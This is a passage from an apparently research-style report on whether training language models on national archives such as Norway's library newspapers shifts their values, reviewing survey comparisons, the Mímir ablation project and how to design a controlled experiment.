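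Persona is the hardest to measure, because it shows only across many conversations. One method is to collect a large number of texts and score them for personality traits. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, did this with 2,500 texts from each of nine models, using five standard personality traits and six emotions. The typical difference was only 0.3 percentage points, so general trait scores are probably too blunt for an archive. A researcher would do better to choose a few dispositions that the archive might plausibly affect, such as deference or formality. (Some researchers look for a persona in the model's internal activity instead.)

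### Language, wording and context

Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, they trained a small classifier to tell the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to find where the neutral passages fell between the two. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in their position, and model accounted for 12 percent.

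Those are shares of a small part of the total variation. Differences among the ten prompts, within a single model, language and topic, made up 88 percent of the total. The choice of model therefore accounted for only about 1.4 percent, and a single answer is almost worthless as evidence of a model's position. The method could also miss a shift caused by an archive, because it measures each model against its own idea of the two sides. If an archive moved the "for", "against" and "neutral" passages together, the neutral point would not change.

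Asking in a country's language does not reliably bring a model's answers closer to those of people in that country. Liu and colleagues found that it helped in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. In a test that named no country, Wedgwood and colleagues found effects ranging from a loss of 0.034 to a gain of 0.012. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) included Danish, which is close to Norwegian, and found no consistent link between how well models handled a language and how closely they matched its speakers' values. It tested older models, from the Gemma and GPT-4o generation, but its result is still a reason not to take good Nynorsk as a sign of Norwegian values.

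Wording can change the side a model takes. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same questions with terms from opposite camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the model's position in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. The higher figure is more relevant here because national models mostly start from open weights, and Gemma 3 was among the open models tested. Translation makes wording harder to control. A translator who rendered "immigrants" as *fremmedkulturelle* ("people of foreign culture") instead of *innvandrere* would make the Norwegian version loaded. Old newspapers also contain many once-ordinary words that are now loaded, and a model trained on those newspapers might react to such words differently from its twin.

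Measured values also depend on the task. Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They used the choices to calculate the rate at which each model would trade one outcome for another. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, although the overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed. In a similar test of preferences between countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing.

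The version with no task produced formal, hedged reasoning, and its rankings in the trading test were among the furthest from the rest, so it was not a neutral midpoint. Researchers who test an archive only with questions that set no task could therefore miss its effect. For example, a model trained on newspapers might have changed mainly in how it writes news.

### Whose values to compare with

The population's average answer is the simplest target, but it may describe nobody. If half of a country wants far more wolves and the other half wants none, a model that matches the average perfectly will answer that the present number is right, which neither half believes.

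Comparing whole distributions avoids this, but researchers also need to look at the spread of answers directly. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey answers, then had them play people from 14 countries. The models' match with real respondents improved by up to 11.9 points. But their answers for people from different countries became much more alike, with a diversity score below 11 for every trained model, compared with 37.9 for real people. The models had largely learned to give the most popular answer. Training on an archive might not have the same effect as this fine-tuning on survey data, but the study shows that a better match can come from flattening opinion.

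Groups within a nation also disagree. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey and found that the models agreed more with richer and better-educated people. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 social characteristics combined. Since educated people write most newspapers and books, an archive could move a model closer to Norway's professional class and further from other Norwegians, and a comparison between countries might show this as progress.

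The European Social Survey may suit a European archive better than the World Values Survey. The round that Wightman and colleagues used dates from 2023 and 2024, and models are less likely to have memorised its questions and results. There is also better evidence that people in different countries understand its questions about personal values in the same way. Neither survey can serve as a target for a corpus from 1950. Daryani and colleagues show for 40 countries that values change, sometimes in both directions, so a model that matches today's Norwegians less well might be closer to Norwegians of that time.

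A test should treat the official position and public opinion as separate targets, for example on EU membership in 1994. Laws and government statements don't necessarily reflect what people think, but they are essential for testing the fear that an archive carries the state's values. The scenarios by Arif and colleagues have a similar limitation. They rely on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work that describes other countries' customs, so a high score means agreement with its description of Indonesians, not necessarily with Indonesians themselves.

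*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) goes further and rejects survey statistics as a way to assess cultural alignment. That seems right for the broad claims that supporters of national models make about "culture" and "experience", since a questionnaire covers little of either. But it seems too strong for values. Surveys record what people think is right and important, and no other source does so for whole populations in a comparable form.

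### A minimum test set

For a Norwegian archive, five tests would cover the main possibilities at a reasonable cost. Each compares a model trained with the archive to a matched model trained without it.

| Test | How to run it | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers to about 100 survey questions | Count repeated answers, with no country named | A change in values |
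| Predictions of how Norwegians answer the same questions | Ask for percentages | A change in knowledge |
| About 50 statements on Norwegian politics, each with its opposite | Include issues on which voters and the government disagreed | A change in political lean |
| Texts on the same issues, as chat replies and as news articles | Blind paired judging, with Norwegian readers checking a sample | A change that users would notice |
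| Conflicts between authority and individuals, in settings unrelated to Norway | Have the model choose an action, then write advice | A change in disposition, and perhaps in persona |

Researchers should run every test in Bokmål, Nynorsk and English, with around ten wordings of each question. They should settle the wordings and the scoring before they see any results, and count refusals separately. Base models do not answer questions reliably, so researchers would instead compare the probabilities of different answers, or have the models continue the opening of an editorial.

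They should also train one of the two models twice, changing only the random order of the text. Two runs on identical data never produce exactly the same model, so an archive's effect has to be larger than the difference between those runs. If only the predictions improve, the model has learned about Norwegians from the archive, but its own answers have not changed. If the model's news articles change but its chat replies do not, it has learned to write like a Norwegian newspaper, and most people who chat with it will not see a difference.

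## Comparing finished national models with other models

Those tests require someone to train a matched pair of models first. It is much easier to ask an existing national model and a general one the same questions and see which model's answers are closer to those of the country's people. Researchers have made several such comparisons since 2024. They are only loosely analogous to a test of a national archive, because most developers of national models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much library or broadcaster text a model was trained on. The comparisons test the broader claim that a model built in a country will understand or resemble the people who live there.

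### Knowledge of the home country

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. They counted a model as national if a domestic company or institution had built it, largely with local data, as an alternative to the dominant English-centred models. The national models included Mistral from France, Qwen from China, HyperClovaX and Exaone from South Korea, Typhoon from Thailand and a Nordic model from the research centre AI Sweden. They compared these with two American models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.

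The models first answered multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The last column below gives the best score by any other foreign model in the same size group.

| Language | National model | Its score | GPT-4o | Best other foreign model of its size group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 72B | 85% | 82% | 68% |
| French | Mistral 123B | 95% | 98% | 90% |
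| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% | 57% |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Norwegian | AI Sweden's Nordic model, 8B | 61% | 95% | 62% |

Chae and colleagues conclude that training mainly on domestic text does not guarantee a better understanding of the country. GPT-4o beat every national model except Qwen, but the last column shows that the three large national models outscored the other foreign models they were compared with by between 5 and 17 points. This suggests some home advantage that GPT-4o's general strength mostly outweighed.

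The Thai and Norwegian rows are the most relevant to Borealis, because Typhoon and the Nordic model both started from Llama 3 8B and went through continued pretraining. Typhoon in Thai and the Nordic model in Norwegian each scored about one point below Llama 3 8B, which is roughly one question on the Norwegian test. The extra training therefore had no measurable effect on this kind of knowledge, although the models also differed in their post-training.

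Fifteen native speakers, two or three per language, then scored written answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. On advice about Norwegian social situations, GPT-4o scored 5.0 for fit with local norms, Llama 3 8B 2.9 and the Nordic model 1.8. But the Nordic model also scored only 1.3 for fluency, compared with Llama's 2.6. Readers can hardly judge the norms in an answer they can barely follow, so the 1.8 is poor evidence about the model's values.

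The Korean results are more informative because both leading models wrote good Korean. GPT-4o scored higher than HyperClovaX on advice (4.8 to 4.3) but lower on continuing a passage from a Korean novel (4.3 to 4.7). With about three readers, one extra point from one reader could explain the second gap.

### Closeness to the country's people

A model can pass a citizenship test without sharing the citizens' values. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing values by comparing answers from Poland's Bielik, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with people's answers to the World Values Survey. They had each model answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, and rate how important God was in that person's life from 1 to 10. The survey's latest wave has no Polish data, so they used Slovak answers instead.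 The table gives each model's average distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Respondents | Bielik 11B (Poland) | Gemma 3 12B (United States) | Qwen3 4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| American | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

Czolgowski and Iyasele compare the three figures for each model and find that no model is closest to its home country. But some countries are easier to match than others. More than half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, for example, while Slovaks and Americans spread their answers across the scale. Someone choosing a model for Slovakia would compare the models within the Slovak row, where Bielik does best.

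Bielik also does best in the other two rows, so it may just be better at playing roles. If it had a regional advantage, its lead should be largest for Slovaks. This is true against Gemma, where the lead is 0.057 for Slovaks, 0.026 for Chinese people and 0.005 for Americans, but against Qwen the lead is smallest for Slovaks. One survey question and a stand-in population are not enough to establish whether Bielik has a regional advantage, and this kind of role-play tests knowledge of Slovaks more than the model's own values.

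Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, put more work into collecting the human data for the comparison. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened participants for nationality, residence, language, family background and the culture they identified with, and recruited across ages, sexes and regions or ethnic groups. Participants worked only on questions that they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, distinctiveness and realism. They ranked the values at stake and wrote an answer, once from their own perspective and once based on what they thought their community expected.

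People's own answers can differ from those they give on behalf of their community. When considering whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight, one Singaporean participant ranked modesty first for the community but personally ranked rewarding competence and achievement first.

Yao and colleagues compared these people with three groups of models:

- General models from the GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families.
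- Regional models, namely LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION from Singapore.
- Twenty-two versions of Qwen3.5 27B, each of which they had fine-tuned on cultural data for one country.

On a standard questionnaire about personal values, the models' default answers matched the communities poorly. In all three groups, telling a model to answer as a member of the culture improved the match, but a random subset of real participants still came much closer to the full sample. Yao and colleagues do not single out the regional models as closer than the other models. The improvement from role-play may be partly due to language, because the default answers they analysed were in English and the role-play answers were in the local language, except in Singapore.

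The models were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to participants' own values, and closer to adults under 45 than to older adults. Newspapers probably have a similar bias towards publicly visible norms, so training on a newspaper archive might bring a model closer to what Norwegians think other Norwegians believe.

Re³Culture reports two further results that make "the nation's values" a difficult target. Demographic groups within a country differed from each other almost as much as the countries did, by an average of 0.306 points compared with 0.354. Participants' questionnaire answers also predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A national model could therefore match its country's survey answers and still give advice that people there would not give.

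### Whether models share their makers' outlook

Some researchers have asked whether models resemble their developers instead of a population. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations. Each model then judged, in a new conversation, how favourable its own descriptions were. The models included GigaChat and YandexGPT from Russia, Jais from the United Arab Emirates, Silma from Saudi Arabia and Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values.

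The models' judgments differed by region. The Arab models differed most from the rest and were less favourable to figures associated with equality and minority groups. Teuken was an outlier in the opposite direction when it wrote in French or Spanish. American models writing in English judged Hong Kong opposition politicians much more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did, while the Chinese models judged Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably.

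Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, also found that models resemble people in their home countries. They gave two American and two Chinese models 281 statements from a debate website. For example, the American models generally agreed that governments should ban unpaid internships, while the Chinese ones tended to disagree. On six cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power, each pair followed the pattern of its own country's people. But this comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed, so it exaggerates the difference between them. The study also used models from the same four families to help assign each statement to a cultural dimension.

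A Swiss study found no such effect. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to 67 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, with those of 184 members of parliament. The models came from five countries, none of them Switzerland. They all fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliamentary average, and the developer's country did not predict a model's position within that region.

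The content of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement. The US and Chinese governments differ over the reputation of a Hong Kong activist but not over a Swiss minimum wage. Developers seem to influence their models' answers mainly on subjects in which their government or market has a strong interest. That influence could come from the choice of training text, post-training or the system prompt, and Buyl and colleagues' method cannot separate these.

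Barmettler also found that a model's apparent politics depended on the test format. He had nine models vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the government's information booklets. One refused nearly every vote. The other eight had agreed more with the Social Democrats than with the Centre party on Smartvote, by 4 percentage points, but in the referendums they agreed more with the Centre, by 22 points. Grok voted no on 94 percent of the proposals and Mistral on 83 percent, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. If all the proposals had been progressive, this tendency to vote against change would have looked like conservatism.

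GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 98 percent of the votes. The votes took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so it may have memorised some of the results. A model that has memorised how a country voted can appear to share its people's views, and training on a newspaper archive would make such memorisation more likely.

### A dataset of values instead of an archive

Developers can train a model directly on the values they want it to hold. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) did this for Sri Lanka in *LKValues*. They surveyed 205 volunteers and kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed, such as hospitality and respect for tradition. They then had a language model turn news articles from 2009 to 2023 into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supported one of the values. They fine-tuned three models on most of these situations, together with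 50,000 general exercises in Sinhala.

The test had 1,000 items in English and Sinhala, each asking which of two statements was justifiable. Some models often failed to give a valid reply before the training. If those failures count as errors, their accuracy on valid replies alone can be worked out:

| Model | All replies, before | All replies, after | Valid replies only, before | Valid replies only, after |
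|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B (all weights trained) | 61.0% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (few weights trained) | 64.5% | 73.6% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B (few weights trained) | 73.4% | 56.9% | 73.5% | 57.0% |

About half of the smaller Qwen model's gain came from learning to reply in the right format. The larger Qwen model's gain disappears when that effect is removed, and Aya got worse. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3 percent without any of this training, so the test probably depends more on reading Sinhala and on widely shared moral judgment than on anything specific to Sri Lanka.

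This training set came from newspapers, but every example names a value and supports it, whereas a newspaper archive seldom names the value at stake and also includes opponents' letters. Success with this kind of training set would show that targeted training can shift a model's answers, which is much easier than shifting them with unlabelled text.

Targeted training can also have side effects. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik on 1,180 survey answers from the five American groups it matched worst. They left out all questions on religion, but Bielik's distance from those groups on the question about God still fell by 16.8 percent. After the training, the groups it matched worst were all made up of elderly Chinese people.

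### What else differs between finished models

Even if a national model clearly outperformed other models, the comparison would not show that its heritage corpus was the cause, because finished models differ in many other ways.

| Difference | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Bielik has 11 billion weights and the Qwen model beside it has 4 billion | A larger model may follow instructions and play roles better |
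| Starting model | Typhoon and the Nordic model began as Llama 3 | Much of what they express may come from Meta's training |
| Post-training | Prompts designed to defeat safety training worked two to three times as often on these two as on Llama 3 | A change in refusals or tone can look like a change in values |
| Language | Yao and colleagues' default answers were in English and most role-play answers were not | The language may shift the answers |
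| Developer | Chinese and American models judge Hong Kong politicians differently | Company policy or law may explain the difference |
| Test set-up | Czolgowski and Iyasele ran Gemma with different software from the other two models | Gemma's habit of answering 7 for almost everyone may be partly technical |

Better questionnaires do not remove these differences. *GYROval* (2026) reports that models keep the same rank order on cultural values across roles, topics and languages, even when their scores shift by more than a fifth of the scale. Such a ranking can be reliable, but it doesn't explain why one model ranks above another.

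Researchers could still learn more from comparing finished models. They could compare a national model with the model it started from, which removes the differences in size and origin. They could also measure how close its survey answers are to those of several populations. If Borealis's answers were closer than Gemma's to those of Norwegians, but also closer to those of Danes and Americans by the same amount, Borealis would have become better at answering surveys in general. A gain among Norwegians alone would be more interesting, although it could still come from the web text that makes up three quarters of what the library added.

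### The case for national models

Supporters of national models can reply that the models are meant to offer good language and local knowledge, which these comparisons do not measure. Chae and colleagues partly agree. They see value in supporting languages that the large developers neglect, and Korean readers found that Llama 3 8B, which does not officially support Korean, wrote awkwardly and misattributed cultural details.

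The knowledge tests were also narrow. Citizenship exams cover facts that every newcomer is meant to learn, so the answers are widely available online. A library's collections are more likely to help with a question about a shipyard that closed in 1978 or a dispute on a town council. Chae and colleagues' Norwegian exam questions were in Bokmål, so they could not test whether a national model handles Nynorsk better. All ten models are from the 2024 generation, which both Borealis and the current general models have superseded.

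These are good reasons to build a national model, and the library's Mímir experiment supports the one about quality. But these reasons do not support the claim that national text gives a model the nation's values. A fairer test of local knowledge would use questions from newspapers that are not on the open web.

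## Training matched models with and without the archive

Comparing finished models can't isolate an archive's effect because the models differ in too many other ways. Isolating it requires an ablation, in which researchers train models that differ only in whether their training data includes the archive. The closest example so far is Norway's Mímir project of 2024, which trained models with and without the National Library's copyrighted books and newspapers. The project measured the models' performance on Norwegian tasks, but nobody appears to have tested them for values.

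### How the Mímir project worked

The Mímir project began after Norwegian rights holders asked the government in November 2023 to compensate them for the use of their work in training generative AI. The government told the National Library of Norway to produce evidence for the negotiations. According to the library's *The Mímir Project* (2024), it formed a consortium with the University of Oslo and NTNU in January 2024, which had six months to assemble the text, train the models, put together a set of tests and report. The consortium's members later published the experiment as a conference paper, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025).

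The consortium built a base corpus of 40.1 billion words, which left out material under Norwegian copyright, and an extended corpus of 82.1 billion words, which added the library's copyrighted books and newspapers. Newspaper groups and the broadcasters NRK and TV2 also supplied text, though the library gives no separate figure for the broadcasters. Because the consortium separated the text by copyright status, library books old enough to be in the public domain could be in both sets. The comparison may therefore be between a smaller and a much larger amount of archive text.

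The team first trained four core models, each with 7 billion weights. Two started from random weights, one on each corpus. The other two started from the weights of Mistral 7B, an open-weight French model. All four trained for 64,000 steps, each covering about 2.5 million words, or 4 million tokens. The team then made nine more models from the base model that had started from random weights, training each for another 10,000 steps on a different subset of the copyrighted text, such as newspapers alone or fiction alone. Finally, it fine-tuned the four core models on 5,000 example instructions, bringing the total to 17 models. Training them all took 270,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor).

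The tests covered 28 tasks in nine groups, including translation, summarisation, grammar and world knowledge. The table shows the average changes the library reports and how many times each model was trained on the added text.

| Training text | Words added | Passes through the added text | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended set, from random weights | 42.0 billion | 1.9 | +6.73% |
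| Base set, then non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | 1.2 | +6.52% |
| Base set, then newspapers | 9.0 billion | 2.8 | +6.37% |
| Base set, then untranslated books and newspapers | 22.4 billion | 1.1 | +5.51% |
| Base set, then non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | 2.0 | +3.22% |
| Base set, then fiction | 5.3 billion | 4.7 | −1.40% |

(The passes follow from the step size. The library's own round figures are about two for newspapers and more than five for fiction.)

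In each subset run, the first 64,000 steps covered 256 billion tokens. If the batch size stayed the same, the extra 10,000 steps added 40 billion tokens of archive text, or about 25 billion words. That was 13.5 percent of all the training tokens, and all of it came at the end. The Borealis 2.0 preview had only 6.4 billion words of newspapers, added to a model that Google had already trained. If newspapers did not shift a model's values in the amount used for Mímir, they would be even less likely to do so in Borealis.

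### What caused the improvement

Newspapers alone produced almost the whole gain of the extended set, but some of that gain may come from extra training, since the subset models had 16 percent more training than the base model they were compared with. The team could have controlled for this by continuing one more model for 10,000 steps on the base text. The 17 models consist of four core models, nine subset models and four fine-tuned ones, so this control was not run.

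The extended model trained for as many steps as the base model, but it also had the advantage of less repetition. Over 160 billion words of training, it went through its corpus about twice, while the base model went through its own four times. Any 42 billion words of decent new text would have reduced the repetition. The new text also didn't all come from the archive. The subset that combines copyrighted books and newspapers has 26.1 billion words, which leaves about 16 billion, or 38 percent of the addition, unexplained. Some of this could be text from broadcasters. Some was probably text in other languages, since the team balanced each corpus by language and adding Norwegian text left room for more foreign text.

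The tests may also have favoured models trained on newspapers. NbAiLab's *mimir-evaluation-suite* includes a task of writing headlines for the newspaper VG, whose owner Schibsted supplied training text, and a set of general-knowledge questions named after NRK. A model trained on more journalism has an advantage in writing headlines, whether or not its Norwegian is better overall.

None of this makes it likely that the archive was useless. Training on fiction for the same 10,000 extra steps as newspapers lowered the average, so the kind of text clearly mattered. Fiction also made the models' writing more varied but their grammar and punctuation worse. The library calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate who wrote a novel of over a thousand pages without full stops. This is the closest result in Mímir to a change of disposition. The models picked up habits from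 the novelists that tests designed for ordinary prose counted as errors.

In the warm-started models, the extended set made much less difference. The library describes the gap as very small and does not know whether it is statistically significant. Repeat runs from another project show roughly how much scores vary by chance. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times on different samples of the same corpus. The average over ten tasks was 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7 percent, but the score on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a 6.73 percent gain in the average, but it could easily explain a small gap on a single skill. These figures understate the chance variation because the three runs shared the first nine tenths of their training.

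Fine-tuning on 5,000 instruction examples improved all four core models by similar amounts, and the library concludes that the advantage of better pretraining text carried over. But a commercial assistant's post-training uses far more examples, so this is weak evidence about whether an archive's influence would last.

Mímir achieved its original purpose. The English version of the library's newspaper contract, Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026), cites the project as having established the "substantial value" of copyrighted text for training. Mímir's results support that claim, at least for models trained from scratch. The project did not test whether such text makes a model reflect Norwegian experience, which is another aim of the contract.

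### The nearest thing to values

One of the nine groups of tests, "fairness and truthfulness", has three tasks, according to NbAiLab's documentation. Two test whether a model repeats common false beliefs. The third tests for bias with pairs of sentences, and the score depends on which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. In similar English tests, one sentence might call Italians lazy and the other might call them diligent. A model could become both more truthful and more prejudiced without changing the group's combined result.

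The library's account of the results is also inconsistent. Its text names the warm-started extended model as the best in this group, but its ranking of the core models puts the warm-started base model first:

| Model | Fairness and truthfulness | Norwegian language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, random weights | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Extended, random weights | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Base, warm start | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
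| Extended, warm start | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The text also lists the warm-started base model among the best at Norwegian, but the ranking puts it third. Swapping the two skills in the text would remove both contradictions, so the mistake is probably in the text, not the ranking. If so, the extra text moved the model up one place in fairness and truthfulness when training began from random weights, and down two places when it began from Mistral. Ranks do not show how large the differences were, and there is only one model of each kind, so Mímir gives no reason to think that the archive made models fairer or less fair.

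A test of values would also have to score models differently, by averaging over the prompts. For each task, the team used the best score from several prompts and several numbers of worked examples. This is reasonable when an answer can be right or wrong, but a question about whether children should obey their parents has no best score. Choosing the most "Norwegian" answer among six prompts would make any model look more Norwegian than it is.

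### How much models differ by chance

One model per corpus is not enough, because models trained with the same recipe can score differently on tests of social bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of training text and social bias, tested ten models with 410 million weights from *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of fifty training runs that repeat the same recipes with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the text. The ten models' overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on one stereotype test and 0.84 on another. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.44 points.

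Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models, each trained on a different corpus. In one series they mixed Dolma 1.7, a collection of text from many sources, with DCLM, a collection of filtered web text. A score of 50 percent would mean no preference for stereotypes.

| Share of DCLM | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped sentence preferred | 60.97% | 61.82% | 61.40% | 63.49% | 61.92% |

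Much of the pattern in these scores could be chance. If a source influenced the score in a simple way, the score should move steadily in one direction as the source's share grows, but these scores rise, fall, rise and fall again. The highest and lowest are 2.5 points apart, and with a standard deviation of 0.84, five models trained on identical text would typically span about 2 points. That standard deviation is only a rough guide because it comes from smaller models trained on another corpus.

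The same problem affects the tests that removed one source at a time from Dolma. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance rose whichever source the researchers left out. The one model trained on the full corpus may have scored low by chance, which would make every other model look worse. This is more likely than every source reducing this kind of bias. Mímir compared its nine subset models with a single base model, so a base model that happened to perform badly would have made all the subsets look better.

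Chance can even reverse the result of a comparison that trains each model only once. Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained small models on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or a modern mixture of dialogue, children's language and simple articles. This is close to a heritage comparison, although they tested only skills, not values or dispositions. They trained each pair of models with two random seeds. The models trained on the modern mixture did better in all 20 comparisons on grammar. The encyclopaedia models did better in 18 of 20 on keeping track of objects in a described scene, but in one pair the encyclopaedia model led by 13.7 points with one seed and trailed by 7.4 with the other.

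*PashtoCorp* (2026) ran a similar test on broadcast text, retraining a multilingual model on Pashto text several times and leaving out one source each time. Without news radio, which made up 35.6 percent of the documents, the model was worse at recognising names. The runs were very short, at 400 steps each, and the evaluation again covered only language skill.

### Designing the missing experiment

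A valid test must replace the archive with an equal amount of other text. Otherwise, any difference between the models could come from the amount of text they were trained on. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) used this kind of control to study how posts by AI agents affect a model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on about 232,000 such posts and another on an equally large sample from Reddit, so that they could separate the effect of the agents' posts from the effect of training on any forum.

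A Norwegian experiment needs two replacements, because there are two things worth knowing. A ministry deciding whether to pay for newspapers wants to know how they change a model compared with the web text it would otherwise use. Someone interested in curation wants to know whether newspapers differ from other Norwegian writing about the same events. (A study of Chinese state media also used three corpora to separate such effects.) With invented but realistic amounts, the models would be:

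| Model | Text all three share | Added text | What comparing it with the archive model would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 92 billion tokens, without newspaper websites | 8 billion tokens of newspapers | |
| Matched control | The same | 8 billion tokens of other Norwegian text from the same years and on the same topics | The effect of journalism and editorial selection |
| Web control | The same | 8 billion tokens of ordinary Norwegian web text | The effect of buying the archive |

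To build the matched control, researchers could group all documents by year, topic and length, then replace each newspaper article with another document from the same group. They should not match documents by political lean, because if newspapers lean differently from blogs and public reports, that difference may be what changes the model, and matching would remove it. They can still run a classifier like that of Ceron and colleagues on all three sets to record how they differ before training. They also have to remove newspaper websites from the shared text, because otherwise every model would train on some of the archive.

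This works only for recent decades. There are no web pages from 1950, and far too few private letters and local pamphlets survive. Danish newspapers from the same year would be a sensible control for nationality, but they would also change the language, and translating them would add the translation program's style.

The training corpora should contain equal numbers of tokens. Vaira and colleagues matched their corpora by words and found that the modern one produced 1.37 times as many tokens, partly because each corpus had its own vocabulary of word pieces, so they had to run an extra comparison to check that this did not explain their results. Using one vocabulary for all the models avoids most of the problem. The researchers should also give the added texts equal numbers of passes, which Mímir's subset runs did not do. As an alternative to those runs, the library's report mentions removing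 one subset at a time from the extended set and training a model from random weights on the rest. It estimates that comparing the two approaches would take about five times the computing power.

The number of seeds needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and there are n models per corpus, the standard error of the difference between two corpora is σ√(2/n). If σ is 1.21 points, as in the first of the stereotype tests, a difference of up to about 3.4 points could easily be chance with one model per corpus. With five models per corpus, the limit falls to about 1.5 points. Researchers could reduce it further by giving the three models in each set the same starting weights and the same order of shared text.

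### Tests, timing and post-training

Researchers should publish the questions and scoring rules before training. With 100 survey questions and the usual 5 percent threshold, about five will show a "significant" difference by chance, and it is easy to come up with explanations for them afterwards. One candidate for the main test is the Norwegian version of a moral questionnaire that covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses it to compare six models with 1,282 Norwegian respondents. One of the paper's prompts includes the statement that Norwegians put care and fairness above the other three, which reveals much of the answer, so researchers testing an archive should ask the questions without that statement.

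Researchers could also predict which answers should change. Yahia and colleagues compared how often words occurred together in the training text with how often they would by chance. Models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when the corpus linked its words more closely, and this relationship appeared within the first few thousand steps of training. Before training any models, the Norwegian researchers could identify associations that are much stronger in the newspapers than in the control text, such as "strike" with "rights" rather than "disruption". If answers on those subjects moved in the predicted direction and other answers did not change, chance or general improvement would be a poor explanation.

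The timing of the archive text may matter as much as the amount. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to the right design in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, although they used no archive. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of the same documents, adding short first-person comments based on a written set of values for some of the models. The comments made up 0.55 percent of the text. When they appeared throughout pretraining, the model put truthfulness and justice first in moral dilemmas. When they appeared only in the final stage, the model's priorities hardly differed from those of a model trained without them.

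The comments stated values outright and the post-training reinforced them, so it would probably take much more newspaper text to have a similar effect. But the result on timing is a reason for caution about Mímir's subset runs and Borealis, which add archive text to a model that has already had most of its training. The Norwegian experiment should therefore also include a warm-started pair. If the archive changes values only when training starts from random weights, a country that builds on Google's or Mistral's models will not get that effect.

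All the models should then go through identical post-training, as Minder and colleagues' main models did, and researchers should test them before and after it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that post-training removed most of an earlier effect on personality traits, so testing only the finished assistants could miss the archive's effect. Post-training results can also vary with the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated fine-tuning on the same examples with three seeds, and some biases nearly vanished with one seed but were strong with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern.

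### What it would cost

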